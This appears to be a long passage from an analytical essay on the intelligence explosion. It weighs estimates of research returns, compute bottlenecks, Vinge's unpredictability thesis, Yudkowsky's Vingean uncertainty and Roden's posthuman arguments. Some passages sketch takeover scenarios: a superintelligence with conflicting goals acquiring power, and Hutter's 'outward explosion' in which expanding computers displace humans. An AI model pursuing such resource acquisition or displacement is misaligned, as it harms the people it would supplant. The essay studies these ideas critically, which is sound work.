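| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 2.9 years |

The example assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the doubling time changes more slowly in either direction, but the threshold is still 1.

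### What r seems to be

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, measures efficiency by the computing power an AI needs for a given task and effort by the staff of leading AI companies. The computing power needed has recently fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

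That interval covers the whole table above, from thousands of years to less than three. Other estimates don't narrow it much. According to Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Studies of specific kinds of software have found 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models.

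The central estimate of r, 1.07, is above the threshold of 1, so taken literally it implies an explosion. But ten doublings would still take more than eight years, compared with ten years if r were exactly 1. In the short run, how far r is above 1 matters much more than whether it is above 1, although the debate often treats the threshold as the dividing line between a dramatic future and an ordinary one.

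Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of software progress, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes errors in both directions. Some analyses have used estimates of software progress that are too low, and correcting them would make an explosion more likely. But much of the apparent progress may have come from better training data, or from a few innovations that help mainly when developers train on more computing power. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat it.

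Using a single r also assumes that only the total amount of research labour matters. If that were true, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires the return on each to exceed 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies.

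### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main empirical objection is that research gets harder as a field matures. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured the same decline in several industries, including semiconductors, the one most relevant to AI. According to Thorstad, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7% a year, which means it halved about every ten years. Moore's law continued only because companies kept spending more money and labour on it. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty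 lies in the problems, not the researchers.

He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that r is below 1. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives about 21 doublings over those 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by that number gives an r of about 5, in an industry that economists cite as a leading example of ideas getting harder to find. If every doubling in the number of transistors had also doubled the supply of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in research productivity. The r model already includes the growing difficulty of research, and progress in it accelerates when the supply of researchers grows faster than that difficulty.

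The objection is stronger as a doubt that r will stay constant. Nothing guarantees that it will, and AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data. If r is 1.07 now, a 7% fall would end the acceleration. Thorstad asks for strong evidence that returns will stay high while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, and an estimate based on a few recent years cannot provide it.

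Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that the more closely scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress. This "complexity brake", they wrote, would slow progress in understanding intelligence, however fast computers became. Ray Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design has to fit inside the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concerns the brain, and argued that the brain repeats the same basic structures many times.

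Kurzweil's reply sets a limit on the length of the brain's instructions, but short instructions can still produce something hard to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries. But Allen's argument applies mainly to people who try to build AI by working out how the brain thinks. Good expected AI to be built this way, and wrote that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Machine learning has largely avoided that need, since engineers can train a capable system without knowing how the brain or the system works. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI in the way Allen expected.

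### Bottlenecks

Even if ideas remain plentiful, one slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can run faster and the rest cannot. However fast that part runs, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast as before. The same limit would apply to AI research if people still had to do a tenth of it.

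One answer is that the human share could fall below a tenth. Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, to estimate how fast the share is shrinking. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. On these figures, slow progress in efficiency is more likely to prevent an explosion than the need for human researchers. If AI could do every task but became no more efficient, companies would only be spreading the same chips over more work.

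Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the human share keeps shrinking smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to help with some parts of the work than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. The total computing required falls quickly at first, but never by more than half, because the other process still needs as much as before. Their rough calculation suggests that AI's feedback on AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

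Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers would not achieve much if they had to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute computing for researchers, they should have moved strongly towards computing.

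In the basic model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in research computing per employee. This implies that labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of substitutability was about zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments and an intelligence explosion would almost certainly fail.

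The data aren't good enough to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the effect of changing that number can't be estimated from the data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

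In a middle case, labour and computing each contribute a fixed share to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis from Epoch AI, gives computing a weight of two-thirds. Adding AI researchers then increases only the remaining third, so effective r falls to about a third of the usual estimate. On that assumption, an explosion would require the usual estimate of r to exceed 3, and most central estimates are well below that.

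Proponents answer that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design more careful tests and learn more from small models. Computing could also be a bottleneck without limiting progress very tightly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a standard economic formula in which labour and computing are mild complements. Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but ten years of it would still fit into four months.

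The supply of chips also doesn't have to stay fixed for long. If better AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more computing power and relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model, and it can in principle sustain an acceleration even without better software. But the loop runs only as fast as companies can invest and build, so it is a poor basis for predicting an explosion within months.

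### Physical limits

Thorstad also expects growth to slow because of physical constraints. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are strong objections to a speed explosion in hardware, but weaker ones to a software explosion, which doesn't require better chips. Some software is also close to a ceiling, though. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

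Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that human brains are near that limit. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at the best possible mind. Davidson and Houlden include the distance to a limit on software as an input to their model.

A ceiling on software efficiency would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but it would not prevent one from starting. Suppose the best possible software is about a thousand times more efficient than today's. With r at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, progress would reach that ceiling after ten doublings, in a little over three years. Efficiency would never reach the infinite value in the formula, but the change would still be enormous. The difficulty for proponents is that nobody knows how distant the ceiling is. If software could become only ten times more efficient, there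 would be room for only about three doublings.

### Intelligence and the quantity that grows

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence is not among the things known to grow exponentially. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

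This is a good objection to Kurzweil's treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, but the survey is less decisive than it looks because its results depend on the scale of measurement. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noticed that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match people's intuitive judgements of intelligence, but intuition doesn't help much in judging whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

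The r model mostly avoids the problem because it needs no scale of intelligence. If an AI that does useful research becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, which doubles the research labour however intelligence is measured. But this supports a narrower conclusion, an explosion in the efficiency of AI software. Getting from there to a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice takes a further argument.

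Chalmers had made a similar point with his correlation obstacle. He showed that the argument doesn't need general intelligence if some particular ability, such as programming, improves itself and other important abilities improve with it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how that link could fail: AI might become far better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback. Software progress would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy. An AI that doubled its own efficiency every few months might still have to wait years to find out whether a new drug was safe.

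## Vinge's claim that greater minds cannot be predicted

Good and Chalmers discussed whether machines would become far more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge was more interested in what anyone could say about the world afterwards, and in 1993 he argued that they could say very little. He reasoned that once greater-than-human minds exist, they will make most of the discoveries and decisions that shape events. In his view, people foresee events partly by working out what the minds behind them will do. They can't do this for a mind much greater than their own, so their existing models of the world will stop working.

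Vinge supported the last step with comparisons rather than a proof. He wrote that animals solve problems and invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each solution out in the world. People can test a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such tests even faster would bring a future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

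This is better evidence for rapid change than for unpredictability. A dog can't follow a conversation about mortgages, but it knows roughly when its owner comes home and that someone picking up the lead means a walk. If the comparison holds, people would probably predict a few things about greater minds and miss nearly everything else.

His other evidence came from science fiction. Writers who tried to work out the consequences of technology had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead. By the 1980s they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even stories about travel between planets seemed to lie beyond it. Vinge had met this problem early in his own career. After a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, he tried to write something like a sequel about the first enhanced human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces the rejection letter, in which the editor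 John Campbell wrote, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell may well have been right about fiction, but a novelist needs more than a forecaster does. Anyone can write that a character won the world chess championship, but writing out the winning games is much harder because the author has to find the moves.

Vinge also distinguished two ways of exceeding human intelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The original symposium text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), adds that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

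Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human's from one that is also qualitatively better. The distinction matters because a faster human would still want and fear familiar things. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined only this weaker kind. To show the limits of speed, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. But the example understates the importance of speed, because humans gained new insights over the last thousand years without better brains.

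### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can foresee a stronger player's exact moves, but he argues that people can still predict the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looked best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, and the result could show that he was wrong.

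Arbital, an online reference work on AI, makes this more precise with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the spectator has no idea which is best, each gets 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random, using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to soon blunder and lose.

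The spectator should also take an unexpected move by Deep Blue as a sign that it has found something good that the spectator missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses close to half will be heads, and a coin has no intelligence. Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, answered this kind of objection well with the example of a pinball machine. Knowing the odds of each bounce is enough to predict that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win, because RandomBlue could choose moves with the same odds and lose. The forecaster also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

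Knowing the goal makes this prediction possible, but outside chess the goal is often unknown. The rules of chess define what a player is trying to achieve, and no such rules exist for a new kind of mind. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure they will arrive. To be sure of this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

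Knowing what a greater mind is trying to achieve also gives people little idea of how it will do so. A passenger who is certain of reaching the airport may have no idea whether the car will pass a school at twice the speed limit. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an introductory explainer, describes this as a major challenge in dealing with a superintelligence whose goals might conflict with people's. People could predict that it would succeed, but not what it would do along the way.

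Some predictions are possible even when a mind's goal is unknown. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals often need the same things, such as energy. From this we can predict that a greater mind would probably want power stations, but not what it would use the electricity for.

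The limit on predicting moves is real, but it does not rule out predicting some of them. If someone could predict every move Deep Blue would make, that person could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. But a chess player whose king is in check may have only one legal reply, which any beginner can predict, and someone could predict nine moves in ten and still lose because of the tenth. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, a superintelligence could not surprise them with a better move.

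Predicting an outcome also depends on judging the player's ability correctly. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses how Google DeepMind's Go program could seem to be in an even game and still win. Yudkowsky posted the piece in March 2016, while AlphaGo was winning its third game against a human champion. After AlphaGo lost the fourth, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated what he had written. A puzzling move from a much stronger player is probably good, but it can be a mistake, and a weaker observer may not be able to tell which.

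### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson organized a debate between Vinge and his critics, partly for the magazine *Extropy Online*. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. Eight of the commentators later appeared in a book chapter with the same title by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

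Hanson's own comment disputed Vinge's claim that people would understand posthumans, the successors of humanity, no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that understanding does not depend on a creature's place on a single scale of intelligence. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have language and general reasoning, so someone could explain even a very strange mind to them. They can also work in groups, which already manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson expected a "fog of possibilities" that would make the future gradually harder to foresee, with no sharp cutoff.

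Hanson is persuasive about understanding how a mind works in general, but less so about keeping up with what it does. Deep Blue's programmers understood its method completely, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who understood every step and checked one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to cover one second of its search, which is far too slow to predict its moves.

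The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated Vinge's idea into three claims: that change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could know what came next. He doubted the third even if the first two were true. If people could know nothing about the aftermath, he pointed out, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not expect any action to help. Although this doesn't prove the claim false, hardly anyone acts as if it were true. Vinge himself wrote about how people might guide events towards a better result.

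Bostrom suggested predicting the aftermath from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. There may be only a few likely sets of values, and a powerful enough mind would rearrange the world to suit whichever set it had. The method has the same weakness as the chess example, since it works only if the builders give the machine the goals they intended. Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake, and that even people who knew the goal might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve it, or to imagine living in the result.

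Other constraints apply whatever goals a greater mind has. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, observed that such a mind would still have to obey the laws of physics, and that people have not finished working out what those laws forbid. In 1982, for example, two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Such limits let people rule out some futures with great confidence, but they leave an enormous number open.

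Economics and selection narrow the range a little further. If many greater minds compete, those that waste resources will tend to lose ground, so an outsider can predict that the survivors will tend to be efficient without understanding any of them. Bostrom made a similar suggestion about economic rationality, though he suspected there might be only one dominant mind and therefore no competition. Max More, another commentator, thought that even a superintelligence would need money, equipment and people's cooperation, which would slow its effects on the world.

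Bostrom's boldest prediction was that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Such forecasts depend heavily on what the mind wants. More matter and energy would help with most goals, but a mind that cared only about a small region, or wanted to leave the stars alone, would have no reason to expand.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and still thought it very credible. He intuitively favoured the stronger form, in which superhumans are unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find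 a view like Hanson's more plausible.

One reason was that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It could make decisions much as a person does, while a vast unconscious system gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found such a creature fairly easy to imagine, since people already rely on mental processes they can't observe.

The mild claim is much easier to defend but hard to test, because Vinge gave no measure of how understandable an advance is. Hanson complained near the end of the discussion that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. That is a little harsh, because a loss of understanding is a more specific prediction than big changes, even without a way to measure it.

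### What insiders and outsiders would see

During the same discussion, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity as a horizon that recedes as they approach it. Whether the future is unknowable therefore depends partly on who is looking. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist then at the Australian National University, examined this in detail in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a society of intelligent programs, the "insiders", living in a simulated world. The "outsiders" are ordinary humans who watch from the physical world at their normal speed.

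Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers. At first, outsiders can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion. But they fall further behind, and eventually their equipment can't record the details. They can still measure broad physical properties, such as heat, but Hutter doubts that they would connect these with intelligence. The insiders might send messages slowly enough for humans to follow, but the human brain can absorb only a limited amount. The society would eventually look to outsiders like an interesting physical object, much as a black hole does from a safe distance.

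Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the outsiders would fall behind, even if the insiders were no cleverer than people.

| Insiders' speed compared with humans | Outside time for ten years of insiders' history | Time to watch one insiders' day-long recording made outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 10 days |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 5 minutes | 2,700 years |

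The last column assumes that outsiders record for one of their own days and play everything back at human speed. If the minds ran at a thousand times human speed, the outsiders could understand every conversation, but within a month they would be watching events that were decades old for those minds.

Hutter adds an argument from information theory. An efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. So the more advanced the society became, the more its activity might look like noise to outsiders. But compressed data looks random only to someone who cannot decompress it. A compressed photograph looks like a meaningless string of digits until a computer with the right program turns it back into a picture. The argument shows that outsiders might not recognise intelligence from its signals, but it does not show that they could never understand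 it.

The insiders might not notice anything dramatic either. If their minds, clocks and everything around them sped up equally, a day would feel as long as it did before. Hutter expects that, with a fixed supply of computing power, they would have new inventions, fashions and art, much as people do now. They could easily copy objects but couldn't build faster computers inside the simulation. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

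An outward explosion would be far more dangerous for the outsiders. The computers take over more and more matter instead of becoming more efficient. The outsiders soon have to compete with them for resources, and probably lose. They may try to flee, but the expansion eventually becomes too fast to escape. The outsiders would understand little about the minds displacing them, yet they could predict the most important consequence quite easily. They would understand just as little in the inward case, but it would matter much less to them.

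### Which predictions fail, and how soon

People have never been good at predicting the distant future. *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, points out that nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but it interprets Vinge's worry as a worse problem, that we can't even imagine the possibilities. If people can list the possible outcomes, they can estimate the odds of each and prepare for several. They can't assign odds to an outcome nobody has thought of, and one that present concepts can't describe is even harder to prepare for.

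Forecasters would therefore lose the ability to predict inventions first, because predicting an invention in detail comes close to making it. Strategies and side effects would be nearly as hard to foresee. Forecasts of broad outcomes would stay reliable for longer, if people knew what the greater minds wanted and judged their abilities correctly. Forecasts about what is physically impossible should stay reliable the longest.

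How far ahead people could see would depend on the speed of change. Hanson argued in the 1998 discussion that Vinge's view differed from a widely accepted one essentially in timing. Most people would agree that the world might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge thought it could happen within a few years of superhuman AI. If forecasters can usefully look ten years ahead now, and events begin to move a thousand times faster, ten years of change will fit into less than four days.

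That calculation applies only to activities that speed up when thinking does, and construction mostly doesn't. For a while, a forecaster might be unable to predict next week's software but still predict roughly how many power stations there would be next year.

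## Roden and Simon on why human concepts may not apply

Vernor Vinge's view of greater-than-human minds suggests that people could watch events happen and still lack the concepts to describe them. This would be a deeper failure than getting an election forecast wrong, because the forecaster still knows what an election is. The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, and the historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, give the fullest arguments for taking this possibility seriously. Roden mainly asks whether people could judge the lives of posthumans, and Simon mainly asks whether a single history could include both humans and posthumans.

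### Leaving the human network

Roden begins with a weaker claim than Vinge's. He holds only that descendants of present-day humans could stop being human through a series of technical changes. This might happen without an intelligence explosion, and the descendants need not be better than people in any way. He avoids the word "enhancement" because a technical change might remove one human ability and add another that nobody has a name for. One of his examples is the Borg in *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members have lost most of their ability to think and act for themselves.

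To explain what such beings would leave behind, Roden describes the "Wide Human", a network of people and their languages, institutions, domestic animals and machines. Anything that depends on the network to keep working and does something for it in return belongs to it, so toothbrushes and mobile phones are wide humans. Members of the species *Homo sapiens* are "narrowly" human as well. This broad definition makes sense because tools and culture helped to make people what they are. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk. People can do arithmetic with very large numbers only because they have learned numerals and methods such as long division.

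Roden defines descent just as broadly. A wide descendant is anything that part of the network produces by a technical process, and anything those descendants produce in turn. If a company builds an AI and the AI designs a robot, both are wide descendants of humanity, although neither has human genes. Under the "disconnection thesis", a wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical alteration takes it out of the network, and its own descendants are posthuman too. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) restricts the thesis to agents, because otherwise a discarded phone would count as posthuman.

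By this definition, a very intelligent machine might not be posthuman. An AI that could out-think every engineer would still belong to the Wide Human as long as people built its chips and ran its power stations, as they do for today's AI. A much less intelligent machine might be posthuman if it could power, repair and copy itself without people.

Leaving the network also wouldn't by itself make a being hard to understand. Suppose a crop engineered to resist weedkiller spread into the wild because of that resistance. Roden has more powerful agents in mind, but the plant would meet his minimal idea of an agent because it would maintain itself without people. A botanist could still describe it using human concepts.

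Roden rejects defining posthumans as beings that lack some essential human property, such as the ability to reason about right and wrong. Such a definition would let people judge posthumans by what they had lost, and Roden compares it to the practice of theologians who describe God only by saying what God is not. He objects that biologists explain species without essences, for instance as populations that have stopped interbreeding with others. This part of his case is convincing, according to a review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But his own definition mentions only leaving the network, so it doesn't describe what posthumans would be like, and Roden has to rely on imagined examples for that.

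### Minds without beliefs

People usually make sense of someone by working out what that person believes and wants. Philosophers call beliefs and wants propositional attitudes, which are states whose content can be put in a sentence, such as "Lima is in Peru". Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have argued that nobody can have them without a language. Davidson held that a believer has to understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this requires comparing beliefs with other people in a shared language.

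Roden imagines descendants who share a very rich, non-linguistic medium for thinking. They might no longer need to speak, and the culture that makes sentence-like beliefs possible might disappear. They would then have nothing that corresponded to a belief or a desire. They and unaltered humans might be unable to take part in each other's societies, so the two societies would gradually separate.

Many human concepts would not apply to such minds. Lying means trying to make someone believe something false, and promising and consenting also depend on what people believe and intend. Even the method of predicting a greater mind from its goals would need to change, because it relies on knowing what the mind wants. Outsiders could still record which results these beings tended to produce, as a botanist can observe that a plant grows towards the light without supposing that it wants to.

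Roden's beings would have to lose the old way of thinking as well as gain a new one. Musicians who improvise and drivers who judge a gap in traffic already think partly without sentences, but they still have beliefs. Roden doesn't claim to know whether losing the old way of thinking is feasible.

Roden later described a more extreme case, a "hyperplastic" agent that can change any part of its own structure as finely as it likes. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can deduce one from the other. The agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after its next change, so he concludes that it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. But people can't deduce from physics that coffee will keep them awake either. They learn this by drinking it, and a hyperplastic agent could learn the effects of its changes in the same way, unless it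 kept changing in ways it had never tried. Roden treats such an agent as an ideal limit and accepts that nothing close to it may be possible.

Minds that emerge from a singularity might differ from human minds in experience as much as in thought. Roden borrows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's example of a swarm intelligence made up of many moving units, whose experience might not belong to any single self. Human ethics mostly concerns beings that can suffer, or that can form a plan for their lives and revise it. If a being did not experience itself as having a life, people might not know what it would mean for its life to go well.

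### The posthuman impasse

Present-day technical work might lead to posthumans, so people seem to have a duty to consider whether the result would be good or bad. If posthumans are as strange as Roden's examples, people may be unable to do this. The alternative is to ignore posthumans and consider only the effects on humans and modestly altered humans. That seems irresponsible when the effects might include human extinction. Roden calls this double bind the "posthuman impasse".

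Roden illustrates this with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 runs too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to take part, and inhabited planets are pulverised for more productive uses. Because Stross invented this future, he could decide that it was dreadful, but people facing real posthumans would have to judge that for themselves. Roden warns against assuming that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

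People who lived on one of those planets would not need to understand Economics 2.0 to know that its arrival was bad for them. The impasse is only that they might be unable to judge the value of the lives that replaced theirs, and therefore whether the exchange was a loss overall.

Roden believes there is a way out. His argument has four steps:

1. People ought to assess the posthumans that their technology may produce.
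2. Nobody can work out what posthumans would be like before they exist.
3. Once posthumans exist, people may be able to study and assess them.
4. People therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman, where this would help them to make the assessment.

The second step depends on diachronic emergence, in which a process has a result nobody can infer from its starting point. Roden compares this to the work of the nineteenth-century logicians Gottlob Frege and George Boole, which helped to lay the foundations of programming languages. Forecasters of their time could not have foreseen the effects of such abstract work. This is good evidence that people miss the distant results of research, but it doesn't show that they would learn nothing about a particular kind of posthuman shortly before creating it. The philosopher Mark Bedau, whose account of emergence Roden cites,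 also allows that people may discover an emergent result by simulating the process. A full simulation of a mind might amount to creating one, but a partial simulation could still be informative.

The last inference is weaker. People want to assess posthumans so that they can bring about good outcomes and avoid bad ones. If they can assess posthumans only by creating them, and nobody can undo that, the knowledge comes too late to guide the decision about whether to create them. People also have an interest in knowing exactly what a large nuclear war would do to the climate, but that doesn't give them a good reason to start one.

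The argument works better if the first steps are small and reversible. Roden notes that a disconnection may happen gradually, and that once people have seen an emergent event, they can predict others of the same type. He suggests that some beings might think in both the human way and the new one, and so act as interpreters. A few volunteers who became interpreters could help everyone else decide whether to go further. This supports careful experiments, but not the much stronger claim that people have an interest in making posthumans.

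Roden rejects the objection that precaution should rule the project out, arguing that a principle forbidding any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision, including giving a technology up. A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of harm, and he expects none until a disconnection is close. He is right about the strict principle, but evidence of benefits is lacking too, so the lack of evidence supports watching for warning signs as much as going ahead. The review of *Posthuman Life* also doubts that people would notice in time, comparing them to travellers who realise they have crossed a bridge only when they look back from the far side.

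Roden's later work raises another problem for the third step. By 2018 he held that there are no principled criteria for recognising a disconnection when and where it happens. If so, people might make posthumans without knowing it, and making them would not guarantee any knowledge of them. He also argues that people can't deliberate neutrally about becoming posthuman, because the change would alter who is deliberating and by what standards.

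### A history with no main character

Simon argues that historical narratives normally need a "central subject" to connect their events. In a history of London, that subject is the city, which readers can recognise throughout even though it changes almost completely. The history can cover Roman rule, the Great Fire and the Blitz because they all happened to London.

European philosophers of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries applied the same form to the whole of the past, with humanity as the central subject. Immanuel Kant and the Marquis de Condorcet described the gradual development of abilities that humans already had. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels described a class struggle instead, but their history also ended with a united humanity. Postcolonial and feminist critics later objected that this supposedly universal humanity was largely Western and male, though they could still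 write histories of smaller subjects, such as women or colonised peoples.

Simon argues that posthumanity is a more serious challenge, because it replaces humanity with something else. If a posthuman is not a later stage of the human, no subject survives to connect the two, and there is "only change without continuity" between them.

Simon therefore disagrees with transhumanists about the history of their movement, which seeks to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Nick Bostrom and others trace it to the Enlightenment, but Simon finds two definitions with different aims in Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ*. One aim is to improve the human condition, and the other is to overcome "fundamental human limitations". Only the first resembles the Enlightenment programme, which sought better humans through better societies. The second aims at beings that are better than human, and Simon doesn't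 think their arrival can be presented as humanity fulfilling its potential.

He is right that the two aims differ, but he overstates how far transhumanism departs from the Enlightenment. Condorcet expected medicine to keep lengthening human life, with no limit that anyone could specify, and many transhumanists want much the same. Transhumanism breaks with the Enlightenment only in its more radical aims, such as a mind that no longer resembles a human one.

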